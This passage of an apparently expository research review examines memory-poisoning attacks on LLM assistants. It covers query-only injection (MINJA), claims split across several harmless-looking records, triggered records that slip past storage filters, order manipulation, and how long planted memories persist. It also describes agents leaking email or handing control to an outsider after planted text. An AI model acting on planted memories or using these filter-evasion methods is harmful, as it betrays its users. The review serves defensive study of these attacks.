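If the sceptics are right, planted memories should work less well as an assistant gathers genuine ones on the same subject. Ana's assistant would be hard to mislead about her usual seat if it had booked twenty flights for her. It would be easier to mislead about Norvane, because she has never mentioned the firm and the assistant has no genuine memories of it. A fair test would hold the attack and the number of retrieved entries fixed, add relevant genuine memories a few at a time, and count only attacks that succeed from start to finish. The results with 1,000 entries make it unlikely that a full memory is enough protection by itself.

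If this view is right, false claims should also fail when the assistant checks them against a reliable record. For example, it should trust Ana's bank statement over a planted memory about her rent. It has no such record for checking profile entries about her tastes, so sceptics should expect these entries to remain the weak point even in products that check facts well.

Better models should also be harder to fool, but so far the improvement has been uneven. When Leong asked for a draft, GPT-5 leaked in one of ten runs, GPT-5.1 in all ten, and GPT-5.2 in five. A vendor that relies on the model's judgement would therefore have to test every new version with requests that give the model a reason to act.

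## Whether accumulated text changes what a model believes

The agents in Leong's tests leaked email because they were following a stored rule, which they could have done without believing anything false. Planted memories exploit belief updating only if the model treats stored entries as evidence. If the model only repeats whatever note it finds in its context, the word "belief" adds nothing to the explanation, and deleting the note should end the problem.

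### Ask, expose, ask again

Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again. To test its actions, they compared which software tools it chose before and after the task, and a second model judged which stance each choice reflected.

Two of the four tasks were designed to persuade the model. In debates, models from different families took opposite sides. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds using a single technique on another, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. The other two tasks were not designed to persuade. The model either read political works, up to 80,000 words at a time, or researched the same subjects on the web, and then answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. The table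 shows the percentage of stated answers that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers only the technique of supplying facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
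| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4 changed over a quarter after reading texts with a political leaning. Answers generally moved towards the leaning of the text. But models already disagreed on the debate questions, many of which had no correct answer, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind about a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument. The GPT-5 result is therefore weak evidence of how easily a model would give up a fact.

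Doing research changed stated answers less than reading did in all six models. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, whereas the reading task supplied long passages. Memory stores also hold short notes, so the research results may better indicate how much a planted memory could shift a model's answers.

Stated answers and actions also changed at different speeds. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two rounds to ten, most of the change in stated answers came early, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. They suggest that longer conversations give a model more opportunities to adapt its actions, and that actions also depend on the task's demands and safety constraints. Perhaps a few arguments are enough to change the answer to a direct question because it is about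 the point under discussion, while a choice of tool involves other considerations that the arguments have to outweigh. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Whatever the reason, someone who monitored only an assistant's stated answers could conclude that it had stopped changing while its behaviour was still shifting.

GPT-5 is an extreme case: after research, 1.7% of its stated answers changed, compared with 9.9% of its actions. The text may have influenced the model's choices without affecting what it said. GPT-5 could also be inconsistent in which tool it chooses when it repeats a task, since the figure for actions was almost identical after reading. Giving the model unrelated text between the two measurements would help distinguish these explanations.

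Geng and colleagues also tested which part of a text changed the model's answers. Given the full texts of a selection of conservative works, Grok 4 changed its answers on selected survey topics in 90% of cases. When they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, the figure was still 90%. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than particular statements. However, giving Grok 4 only those 200 sentences also produced 90%, so the relevant statements were enough by themselves. Even so, screening memories by subject may not be enough, because a slanted text may shift an opinion on a topic it hardly mentions.

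All of this text stayed in one context and never passed through a memory store, so the experiment covers only the use stage of an attack. Geng and colleagues also asked the second question right after the task, so their results do not show how long the shifts last.

### Giving up a correct answer

Questions of fact are a stricter test than questions of opinion. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four rounds. After each round, they asked the question again separately and kept the reply out of the conversation. This could detect when a model rejected an argument but would now answer the question differently.

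GPT-4o-mini went from a right answer to a wrong one on 16% of the general-knowledge questions and 57% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, did so on more than 95% of both sets, and 82.5% of its changes came in the first round, so an adversary would have little reason to steer it gradually. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was more resistant on average than the 72-billion-parameter version.

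In another set of runs, the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. When a model eventually gave in, its confidence started at about 4.2 and fell from round to round before the answer changed. So a change that looks sudden in yes-or-no answers may have been building for some time. But asking for a rating also lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject.

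Huang and colleagues also told the models to keep their correct answers even when they met persuasive arguments. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60% to 95%, while the smaller Qwen model's hardly changed. Since the instruction helped GPT-4o-mini without giving it any evidence about the questions, the model had probably been going along with the other speaker in many cases without finding the arguments convincing. The study used mostly small or older models and a single conversation, so current assistants may behave differently.

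### Repetition without argument

Ana's assistant reached 93% confidence in the earlier calculation because it counted five copies of one claim as five pieces of evidence. People make a related mistake that psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even without evidence for it.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant rated a set of statements, for example on how interesting they were, and later rated some of them again along with new ones. Earlier exposure raised the truth rating of a middling statement by 0.26 points among the people and 0.54 points in GPT-3, on a six-point scale. Ratings of interest, importance and cheerfulness did not rise in the same way.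 Truth ratings also did not rise when participants had judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it.

GPT-3 did not retain its first set of ratings, so the researchers put a recap of them in the second prompt. The recap worked much like an entry in a memory store. A note that the model had earlier rated a statement as, for example, quite uninteresting was enough to make it rate that statement as truer.

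Not all newer models show the effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, told four small models to act as social media users and showed each one five short feeds that all contained the same post. The model then rated that post and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for repeated posts than for new ones.

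| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect, with its truth ratings rising more than its other ratings. Qwen rated repeated posts higher on every measure, most of all importance, which looks more like a general preference for familiar text. Llama's increase was tiny, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings showed no statistically significant change. Bouleimen and colleagues contrast this last result with GPT-5's large shifts in debate. GPT-5-nano is a much smaller model, but the tasks also differ, because only the debate supplies arguments.

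An adversary therefore can't rely on repetition without knowing which model the assistant uses. The experiment may also be a poor measure of the risk from planted memories. The models were playing social media users, so they may have been imitating how people respond to familiar posts. On the other hand, the five copies were identical and in the same context, which made them easier to recognise as one claim than notes from separate sessions would be.

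### Beliefs about the user and about other people

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) covers many more sessions, but it tests whether an assistant can keep an accurate profile of the user's beliefs and doesn't measure the assistant's own. It uses 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which a user talks about health, politics, personal values or products. Sometimes the user changes her mind after seeing new evidence, sometimes she contradicts herself, and sometimes nothing happens that should alter her view. The model has to work out what she currently thinks.

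Seven models took the test with and without access to the five most relevant earlier sessions. Access helped them follow real changes but made almost no difference to drift. With access, GPT-4o scored 0.83 out of 1 for following changes supported by evidence but 0.61 for resisting unsupported ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81, respectively. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that adapt readily to a user also drift readily. If they are right, an assistant that quickly accepts that Ana has changed her mind about travel firms will also quickly accept a planted note to that effect.

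However, the drift score compares the direction of the model's update with the direction of the user's actual change, in sessions where the user's belief is not supposed to change. If the user's belief stays exactly the same, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. The published differences must therefore come from small movements in the human annotators' ratings, so they are weak evidence about drift.

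In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) altered stored text and observed how agents then behaved. In their simulation, 64 agents repeatedly divided points between two recipients. The agents favoured their own group when the other group was also AI agents, but the favouritism disappeared when they learned the others were human. The researchers then planted the false idea that the others were not human, either in an agent's profile or in the reflections it stored after each round. Both changes brought the favouritism back.

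The agents chose from 13 options, with 7 as the neutral midpoint and lower numbers better for their own group. In one version of the game, the average choice was 6.7 without interference, 6.4 with an altered profile and about 3 with altered reflections. Only the profile's effect faded over time. But the researchers changed the profile once and added to the reflections after every round, so the comparison doesn't prove that false memories naturally last longer than false profiles.

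Here stored text affected a decision without anyone asking the agents what they believed, which is closer to Ana's case than an opinion survey is. But an agent might have read the planted text as a description of how the game worked and played accordingly. The adversary could also write directly to the agents' stored text, and the human players were imaginary.

### Deferring and playing along

Every result so far leaves it unclear why a model's answers agree with a text. The model may believe the text, may be treating the task as answering from the text, or may be playing a role the text gave it. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by examining models' internals as well as their answers.

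*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares what models say when speaking as historical figures such as Darwin with the scores of a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it reads. A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but the probe still scored the character's outdated beliefs close to other false statements. Putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context had a similarly small effect on the probe's scores.

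Sturgeon and colleagues also had the models state one of the character's false beliefs and then asked whether they were sure. Llama models trained further in the role stood by these beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the character would have accepted. Models with only a prompt or biographical text defended the false beliefs even less. Larger internal shifts occurred only after other kinds of training, which a planted memory doesn't involve.

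*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a similar result with single facts. On simple questions, an ordinary Qwen3-8B model presented a false fact from its prompt as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. In other cases where it went along with the fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. A tool that translates a model's internal state into words also produced terms such as "false" and "wrong" more often than when the prompt contained no fact. After the researchers trained the model on documents about 10,000 invented facts, each with its fact in the prompt, the rate rose from 9% to 86% for facts it had not seen before. Models can therefore learn to treat a prompt as their own knowledge, but this one didn't do so by default.

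*Believe It or Not* (2025), which supplied many of the tests in both studies, found the same contrast when models were pushed to reconsider a false fact. Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it in a debate with a second model or when told to answer according to what they actually believed. Models that had learned it through training mostly kept it, unless it was wildly implausible.

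*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports contrasting evidence from Google's Gemma 3. The researchers replayed two scripted conversations to the model, one about whether it was conscious and one about the spiritual power of chakras, and tracked an internal measure of factuality that they had fitted to basic questions. By the end of each conversation, the measure had reversed for questions on the topic, so that false answers scored as factual, but it stayed about the same for basic science questions. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story.

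Lampinen and colleagues say the reversal fits the idea that a conversation cues the model to play a role. They also warn that a measure which tracks truth at the start of a conversation may not track it later. A reversal could therefore mean that the model changed its view or that the measure stopped working. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their probes might respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't settle whether its beliefs have changed.

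For well-known facts, deference and role-play still explain most of the evidence better than belief does. A model that has read thousands of accounts of a round Earth can weigh them against a note saying the Earth is flat. When it has no other information about a subject, as with Norvane, it will give the same answer to a direct question whether it trusts its notes or merely defers to them.

A model may still phrase a claim differently when it comes from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger found that even their specially trained models often cited the prompt as their source for invented events dated after their training data ended, because they knew nothing else about those events. If Ana's assistant said "according to my notes, you are considering Norvane", she would have a chance to correct it.

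### Tests that could tell them apart

The simplest test is to remove the text and ask again. A model without a memory store will answer as it did before it saw the text, because nothing of the text remains, so the test is uninformative. With a memory store, researchers can learn more by deleting the planted entry and keeping everything the assistant has written since. If the assistant then stops naming Norvane, it was reading from the entry. If it still names the firm, it must be getting the claim from its own later notes.

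Indirect questions can show whether a claim affects more than a model's answers to direct questions about it. Sutradhar and Roger asked models to fix computer code where the right repair depended on the false fact, and to make rough estimates that depended on it through several intermediate steps. For Ana's assistant, a researcher could ask which firm a friend of hers should trust with his card details. An assistant that has come to treat Norvane as trustworthy has a reason to recommend it to him, while one that has only recorded Ana's supposed preference does not.

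A model's actions matter most to the user, but they are the least useful for telling whether it believes a planted claim, because a model that is only deferring or playing a part can also act as if the claim were true. An action is more informative when the claim competes with something else. If a well-known firm offers the same room for less and the assistant still books through Norvane, it is giving the claim real weight, unless Ana's notes simply tell it to use Norvane.

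The first view doesn't require any deeper sort of belief, but it requires the assistant's answers to shift further as the notes accumulate. A model that simply defers to its memory should be as likely to name Norvane after one clear note as after five.

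## Whether many small plants do more than one large one

Attacks through a single document or email already succeed often, so an adversary who can plant one clear note may have little reason to plant five. Spreading the attack over several notes makes sense when the adversary can't plant the clear note directly, or when a filter would reject it. It would also make sense if several notes shifted the assistant's beliefs further than one, as the word "gradually" suggests.

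### Why MINJA needed a series of questions

In the MINJA attack, which Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues later repeated on a fuller memory, the adversary can only ask questions and can't plant the clear note directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared agent that saves each question with the reasoning it used to answer. When someone asks a new question, the agent retrieves the most similar saved questions and uses their reasoning as examples to follow. The adversary wants the memory to contain an ordinary question about one patient alongside reasoning that looks up a different patient, but the agent wouldn't normally produce such reasoning in reply to an ordinary question.

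When an adversary adds a misleading hint to a question, the agent gives the wrong reasoning. But the agent saves the hint as part of the question, so the record no longer resembles what real users ask, and a search is less likely to return it. The adversary then asks again with a shorter hint. This time the agent finds its earlier mistake among its examples and supplies what the shorter hint leaves out. After four or five rounds of shortening, it gives the wrong reasoning in reply to a question with no hint at all. One question would rarely be enough, because each round relies on the records from earlier rounds.

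For each target, Dong and colleagues put 10 or 15 questions through this process and mixed them with 30 or 50 unrelated questions from other users. The table shows how often the agent produced the wrong reasoning for the adversary's questions and, later, for new questions about the same target.

| Agent's task | Model | Planted (%) | Later answers affected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, swapping patients | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
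| Hospital records, swapping medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 |

Planting more records did not always help, evidently because records planted for different targets can interfere with each other. After an earlier MINJA attack with a different target had added records to the memory, a second attack's success rate fell from 50% to 30% for one pair of patients and from 87% to 70% for one pair of medicines.

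The main experiments have no version in which the adversary asks only once, so they don't measure how much the series of questions added. MINJA is also gradual only in that the wording of the question changes step by step. The first question already contains the whole false claim, so an inspector who knows what to look for can catch it. Given a description of the trick, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about swapped patients, but with the same description it flagged none in the shopping task. When asked more generally to flag anything risky, it wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

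### Notes that are harmless until the model reads them together

An adversary can avoid stating the false claim anywhere. Suppose Ana's assistant saves three notes in different weeks: her employer reimburses only bookings made through approved firms, the employer updated its list of firms in March, and Norvane is on the new list. None of the notes contains an instruction or a claim that Ana uses Norvane. When she asks for a hotel, the assistant retrieves all three and concludes that it should book through Norvane. A filter that checks entries one at a time misses that conclusion, because the model draws it only when it retrieves the notes together.

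The five notes in the earlier case repeat one page and support the same claim, so the adversary gains something even if the assistant recalls only one. Here each note supplies a piece the others lack, so the attack may fail if one is lost.

Splitting a false claim into three harmless-looking pieces can help an adversary when a filter screens what the assistant stores. In an invented example, the filter lets through 90% of such pieces but only 10% of openly false notes, and search returns any stored entry 80% of the time. If these chances are independent, the assistant stores and recalls all three pieces 37% of the time (0.9³ × 0.8³), compared with 8% for a single false note (0.1 × 0.8). Without the filter, the single note does better, at 80% compared with 51% for the three pieces. Real pieces on one subject would probably be retrieved together more often than this, but splitting the claim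 still improves its chance of passing the filter while increasing the risk that search misses part of it.

Two attacks from 2026 use planted memories that work together. One is MemCollusion, which its designers aimed at the agent OpenClaw and called a salami attack, a term for frauds that take amounts too small to notice. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect drift in an agent's memory, describes MemCollusion as combining individually harmless fragments into a harmful group. It cites the attack as an example of the mechanism, and the citation is not evidence of how often the mechanism succeeds.

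The other, *MemIncept*, reports that in earlier attacks, records that changed an agent's behaviour tended to look malicious, while harmless-looking ones had less effect. MemIncept instead creates a set of ordinary-looking queries that together push the agent towards one outcome and are close enough to real users' questions for the agent to retrieve them. Across several kinds of agent, these sets clearly outperformed attacks that planted single records. The sets succeeded about as often as openly malicious attacks, and were difficult for both automated filters and human inspectors to spot.

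That is the most direct claim that many small plants work better than one large one. But a set of records also gives the agent more hostile material to find, so some of the advantage could come from quantity alone. To test this, researchers would have to compare a set of records that work together with the same number of records that don't.

Planting more records can help even if the records don't work together. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), a small number of false records of past successes made up a large share of what an agent built on GPT-4o retrieved for ordinary tasks. Another attack, MemMorph, used three planted records to influence which tools an agent chose. It succeeded up to 85.9% of the time, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The agent may have pieced the records together or taken them as repeated evidence, or having three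 records may only have made search more likely to return at least one.

### One record against several

The best evidence on combinations comes from *MemPoison*, whose 1,227 cases fall into three types. In the simplest, a single record states the false claim outright. In a combination, the adversary divides the claim among several records that each look plausible. In the triggered type, a single record has no effect until a particular kind of task comes up, such as preparing a monthly report.

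The table shows how often each type produced the adversary's answer. Many cases are reworded versions of the same scenario, so the third column gives every scenario equal weight. The last column shows the unweighted results when the system used a simple check to reject new entries that seemed to contradict or replace trusted ones.

| Type | No defence (%) | No defence, scenarios weighted equally (%) | Check before storing (%) |
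|---|---|---|---|
| Single record | 45.4 | 51.0 | 4.8 |
| Combination | 51.7 | 52.1 | 22.5 |
| Triggered record | 76.7 | 79.0 | 27.8 |

Without a defence, dividing a claim among several records gained the adversary almost nothing. Combinations succeeded about 6 percentage points more often than single records, but this advantage shrinks to 1 point, well within the margin of error, when each scenario counts equally. With a filter in place, combinations succeeded nearly five times as often as single records. Even then, the most successful type was the triggered record, which needs only one entry and gets past the filter by delaying the harm.

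Combinations often failed because the agent didn't recall all the pieces. Across the defences that screened entries before storage, 39% of combination attacks got every piece into memory but not into the model's context at the same time. The agents retrieved three records per request in the main experiments. When the researchers varied this number, the success rate of combinations rose steeply from about two records upwards. Pushing one piece out of the results was enough to break a combination, so ranking records by how far the system trusted their source cut the success rate of combination attacks from 52% to 17%, while the rate for single records fell only from 45% to 44%.

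In a follow-up analysis of only the attacks that reached the model's context intact, with every piece retrieved, combinations produced the adversary's answer 86% of the time, compared with 37% for single records. Perhaps the model is less likely to accept a record that openly contradicts a genuine one than pieces that contradict nothing.

But the way the researchers built the benchmark also favours combinations. Human reviewers found that the pieces often failed to produce the intended effect together, and rewrote or dropped those cases. Of 4,270 draft combinations, many of them variants of one another, 253 reached the final set. The 86% was therefore measured on combinations that people had already improved, and an adversary who can't see the assistant's memory would find it hard to improve theirs in the same way.

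*MemPoison* also includes a test that can tell pieces from copies. The researchers removed retrieved records, asked the question again, and measured how far the answer moved away from the adversary's target. Let Δ_1 and Δ_2 be the drops after removing one record or the other, and Δ_12 the drop after removing both. The interaction between them is

Ω = Δ_1 + Δ_2 − Δ_12

Suppose removing both records lowers the score by 0.5. If the model needs both, removing either one also lowers it by 0.5, and Ω is +0.5. If the records are copies, removing one changes nothing because the other remains, and Ω is −0.5. If each independently contributes half the effect, Ω is zero. For combinations, the average drop after removing both was 0.48 and the average Ω was +0.18. The records behaved more like pieces than copies, although many could still have had an effect on their own. The score depends on matching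 words, so a single piece, such as one containing the adversary's web address, may account for much of the effect.

### With 50 to 500 records in memory

The researchers repeated the test on two widely used memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, after loading them with 50, 200 or 500 harmless records. About a tenth of these records came from the same field as the attack. On Mem0, they compared searching by meaning alone with searching by both meaning and exact words. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

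| Model | Records | Single, search by meaning | Combination, search by meaning | Single, mixed search | Combination, mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 21.4 | 31.4 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 200 | 15.8 | 12.1 | 41.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 29.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 52.9 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 | 200 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 41.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 500 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 33.2 | 40.7 |

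With the mixed search, combinations produced the adversary's answer more often than single records at every memory size. With a search by meaning, they had a clear advantage only in the smallest memory. At 500 records, GPT-5 gave the adversary's answer for 12% of single records and 8% of combinations. In a fuller memory, more records compete for the three places in the results, and a combination needs more than one of those places. Matching exact words may retrieve the pieces together because they share names and terms, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

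Triggered records did best under every setting here too. At 500 records, they succeeded 30% to 32% of the time with a search by meaning and 44% to 50% of the time with the mixed search. A larger memory weakened every type of attack, as the sceptics expect, but it weakened an attack in several pieces most when the search was by meaning.

### The same records in a different order

An adversary who sends one email a week also partly controls the order in which the assistant learns things. Under conditionalization, order makes no difference to someone who remembers everything. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for models that merge their experiences into a memory step by step.

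Researchers gave each of six models the same records in two orders, one designed to lead to a bad policy, and kept the merging procedure the same. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both without any memory and with the harmless order. On multiple-choice questions, the bad order produced the unwanted answer in 37% of cases with Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, with the other four models in between. The records truthfully described actions that had worked in the situations where the agent took them.

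Pan and colleagues also shuffled the records at random for two models, which shows how much of the effect came from the designed order. DeepSeek V4 Flash still behaved correctly 78% of the time after random orders but 42% after the designed order. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 84% and 62% of the time, respectively.

These results support the first view better than the Dutch book tests do, because they show the same evidence leading to different behaviour depending on the route. But they don't show a belief growing steadily stronger. Further checks found that the effect depended on which record came last and on the merging rule, so in some cases the model may have given too much weight to the latest record. If so, an adversary would do better to plant one well-timed record than a long series.

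In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the number of retained records fixed and changed which ones the memory kept. A misleading selection produced the unwanted answer in 52% to 84% of multiple-choice cases, depending on the model. Giving the model the whole collection reversed most of this effect, raising correct behaviour from 29% to 96% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 48% to 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. This fits the earlier prediction that reviewing related notes side by side should reverse some drift, although the full collection also gave the models more evidence. The adversary in these tests controls which records the memory keeps or how it orders them, which someone who only sends documents usually can't do.

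### Three things that "gradual" can mean

These studies use several records or steps, but they don't all test the same thing. An adversary might cause many writes in one session, as Rehberger did when one document planted dozens of false facts in ChatGPT. The adversary might also spread the writes over several sessions, so that no single conversation contains the whole attack. Or the assistant's belief might change gradually, with each new entry making the false claim a little more credible. An attack can have any one of these features without the others. For example, three notes about an employer's approved firms may arrive months apart and have no effect until the last one completes the argument and the assistant suddenly changes its answer.

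| Study | What happened in steps | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Separate questions to a shared agent, with shorter and shorter hints | Different agents, models and memory conditions |
| *MemIncept* | A set of queries that work together | Attacks that plant single records |
| *MemPoison* | Several records, written one after another | Other cases with a single record |
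| Pan and colleagues | Merging the same records into memory | The same records in another order |

Dong and colleagues come closest to testing writes spread over sessions, since each question is a separate task and the agent carries only its saved records from one to the next. *MemPoison* presents its combinations as the product of several interactions, but it doesn't compare pieces planted weeks apart with pieces planted in one afternoon. Neither study measured the agent's stated confidence in the false claim after each write. Both measured the outcome only after all the records were in place, so their results can't distinguish a sudden change from a slow one.

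Some evidence shows beliefs shifting gradually, but most of it comes from single conversations. Huang and colleagues, for example, recorded a model's confidence falling before it changed its answer. Wang and colleagues studied something closer to a memory store by altering their agents' stored reflections round by round. They argue that these entries accumulate and reshape what the agent believes, but more rounds also meant more hostile text, so the amount of text could explain the effect.

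The security company Lakera reports a gradual shift in an agent with long-lived memory during a laboratory test. After repeated messages through the chat service Discord, the agent opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the test machine. This shows how far a slow attack can go, but without a comparable single-message attempt, it doesn't show that the slow approach was necessary. It is similarly unclear what slowness added to the "slow drift" attacks among the 2,614 simulated ones.

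*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) is another benchmark with part of the right design. It tests whether ordinary use can corrupt an assistant's long-term memory without any attack, and pairs a routine 24-turn conversation with four versions of it that each contain a single injection. It therefore compares accidental drift with one deliberate plant, whereas a test of gradual steering would need a deliberate attack on both sides of the comparison.

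None of these studies clearly compares one large plant with many small ones under an equal budget. Pan and colleagues hold the amount of material constant, but they vary its order or selection, not the number of plants. *MemPoison* starts single records and combinations from the same scenarios, but a combination gets more entries, and the reviewers removed different cases from each type.

It also isn't obvious how to compare the two approaches fairly. Five short notes may contain as many words as one long note, but they have five chances to appear in a search. If they arrive in five emails, the adversary also has five chances to get something stored, and the user has five chances to notice. A fair comparison would fix the false claim, the total length and the number of times the adversary can reach the assistant. An adversary with five emails could put the whole claim in each, divide it among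 them, or send the same five pieces on one day. Researchers would ask the assistant about the claim after every email and repeat the experiment with and without a filter, since *MemPoison* suggests that which approach works better may depend on the filter.

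## Whether a planted belief lasts, spreads or fades

Whether an adversary needs five emails also depends on what happens to the first planted memory. If the assistant keeps retrieving it, or copies it into new notes, one email may be enough. If it fades, the adversary has to keep replanting it. Most studies so far can't distinguish these cases because they test a planted memory in a single later session.

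### One plant, then ordinary work

Yang and colleagues designed *MemoryDojo* to follow a planted memory for much longer. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 task sessions in which an agent does office work, travel planning, banking or messaging. Each of 93 trajectories draws all its tasks from one field. Another 31 mix the fields, and the last 31 repeat those mixed trajectories after a long history of harmless conversation. In most runs, the hostile text appears once, in a tool result during the first task, and the adversary does nothing more. The agent starts each later session with only the user's request and whatever its memory system retrieves.

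The adversary has one goal in each field, such as a $10 transfer to a chosen account or a recommendation of a particular hotel. Only the hotel goal resembles a belief about the world, and the others are closer to standing instructions. The benchmark therefore measures how long a planted memory influences behaviour, which may differ from how long an assistant would hold a false belief.

Yang and colleagues measure that influence in two ways. A run is one trajectory with one memory system and one goal, and a later task is any task after the plant:

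reach per task = later tasks in which the agent did what the adversary wanted / all later tasks

reach per run = runs in which it did so in at least one later task / all runs

They also trace where the hostile material came from each time the agent retrieved it. They call it persistence when the material comes from an entry created by the original write, and propagation when it comes from an entry that picked it up afterwards, either a new one or a harmless one that the system rewrote.

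The table shows the single-field results for an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column gives the results for hostile text that a second model had improved through practice runs on each memory system.

| Memory system | What the agent receives | Later tasks that retrieved the plant (%) | Reach per task (%) | Reach per run (%) | Reach per task, improved text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Up to 5 linked notes, which can keep much of a session's text | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
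| Graphiti | Up to 10 short facts about how people and things are related | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 | 9.3 |
| Letta | Core notes in every session, plus search results | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | Up to 20 extracted facts | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 21.0 |
| Memora | Facts, plus the past sessions they link to | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 29.8 |

Graphiti stored the hostile text about as reliably as A-MEM did, in 98% of runs, but retrieved it little more than a third as often. It keeps a full record of each session but gives the agent only short facts drawn from that record. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the record contained the hostile text word for word, but the retrieved facts left it out. In Memora, by contrast, a search can return a harmless fact whose link then brings in the whole poisoned session.

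Mem0 lost much of the material earlier, storing some version of the text in only 61% of runs. In the other runs, the model that extracts facts may have dropped it. The agent acted on what Mem0 retrieved 14% of the time, compared with 23% to 24% for the other four systems.

Letta's two reach figures, for runs and for tasks, are almost equal, which suggests an all-or-nothing pattern. If the hostile text gets into the core notes, the agent sees it in every session and may follow it in nearly all of them. Otherwise, the text rarely affects the agent. With Graphiti, the hostile text affected more runs than with Letta but far fewer tasks.

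These figures come from complete set-ups that give the agent different amounts of text, so they don't isolate the effect of any one design choice. The model also matters. With the improved text, GPT-5.4 mini retrieved the planted memory from Graphiti in 38% of later tasks but acted on it in only 0.3%. With Memora, the same model acted on it in 49%.

### What makes a planted memory fade

Most planted memories weaken over time. In the mixed trajectories, every system except Letta had lower reach per task more than 30 sessions after the plant than in the first 10. Letta stayed at around 15%, probably because its core notes don't have to outrank other memories in a search. Only six of the 31 trajectories are long enough to include tasks that far from the plant, so the late figures rest on little data.

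A change of subject has a larger effect. With A-MEM, reach per task was 22% in the field the adversary targeted and 4% in the others. With Letta it was 38% and 6%, and with Graphiti 11% and 0%. For most systems, the difference came mainly from the agent using the plant less often once it was retrieved, not from less frequent retrieval. A-MEM still retrieved the plant in 66% of tasks from other fields, compared with 82% in the targeted field. The agent usually ignored it in the other fields because it had little bearing on the task, as with an instruction about bank transfers and a request to rent a car.

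The timing of the plant matters too, because an early entry competes with fewer others. Yang and colleagues also planted the improved text halfway through the single-field trajectories, when the memory already held earlier work. Letta's reach per task was 7% with this later plant, compared with 46% for a plant in the first session. Mem0's was slightly higher with the later plant, at 25% compared with 21%, so planting later doesn't always weaken the effect.

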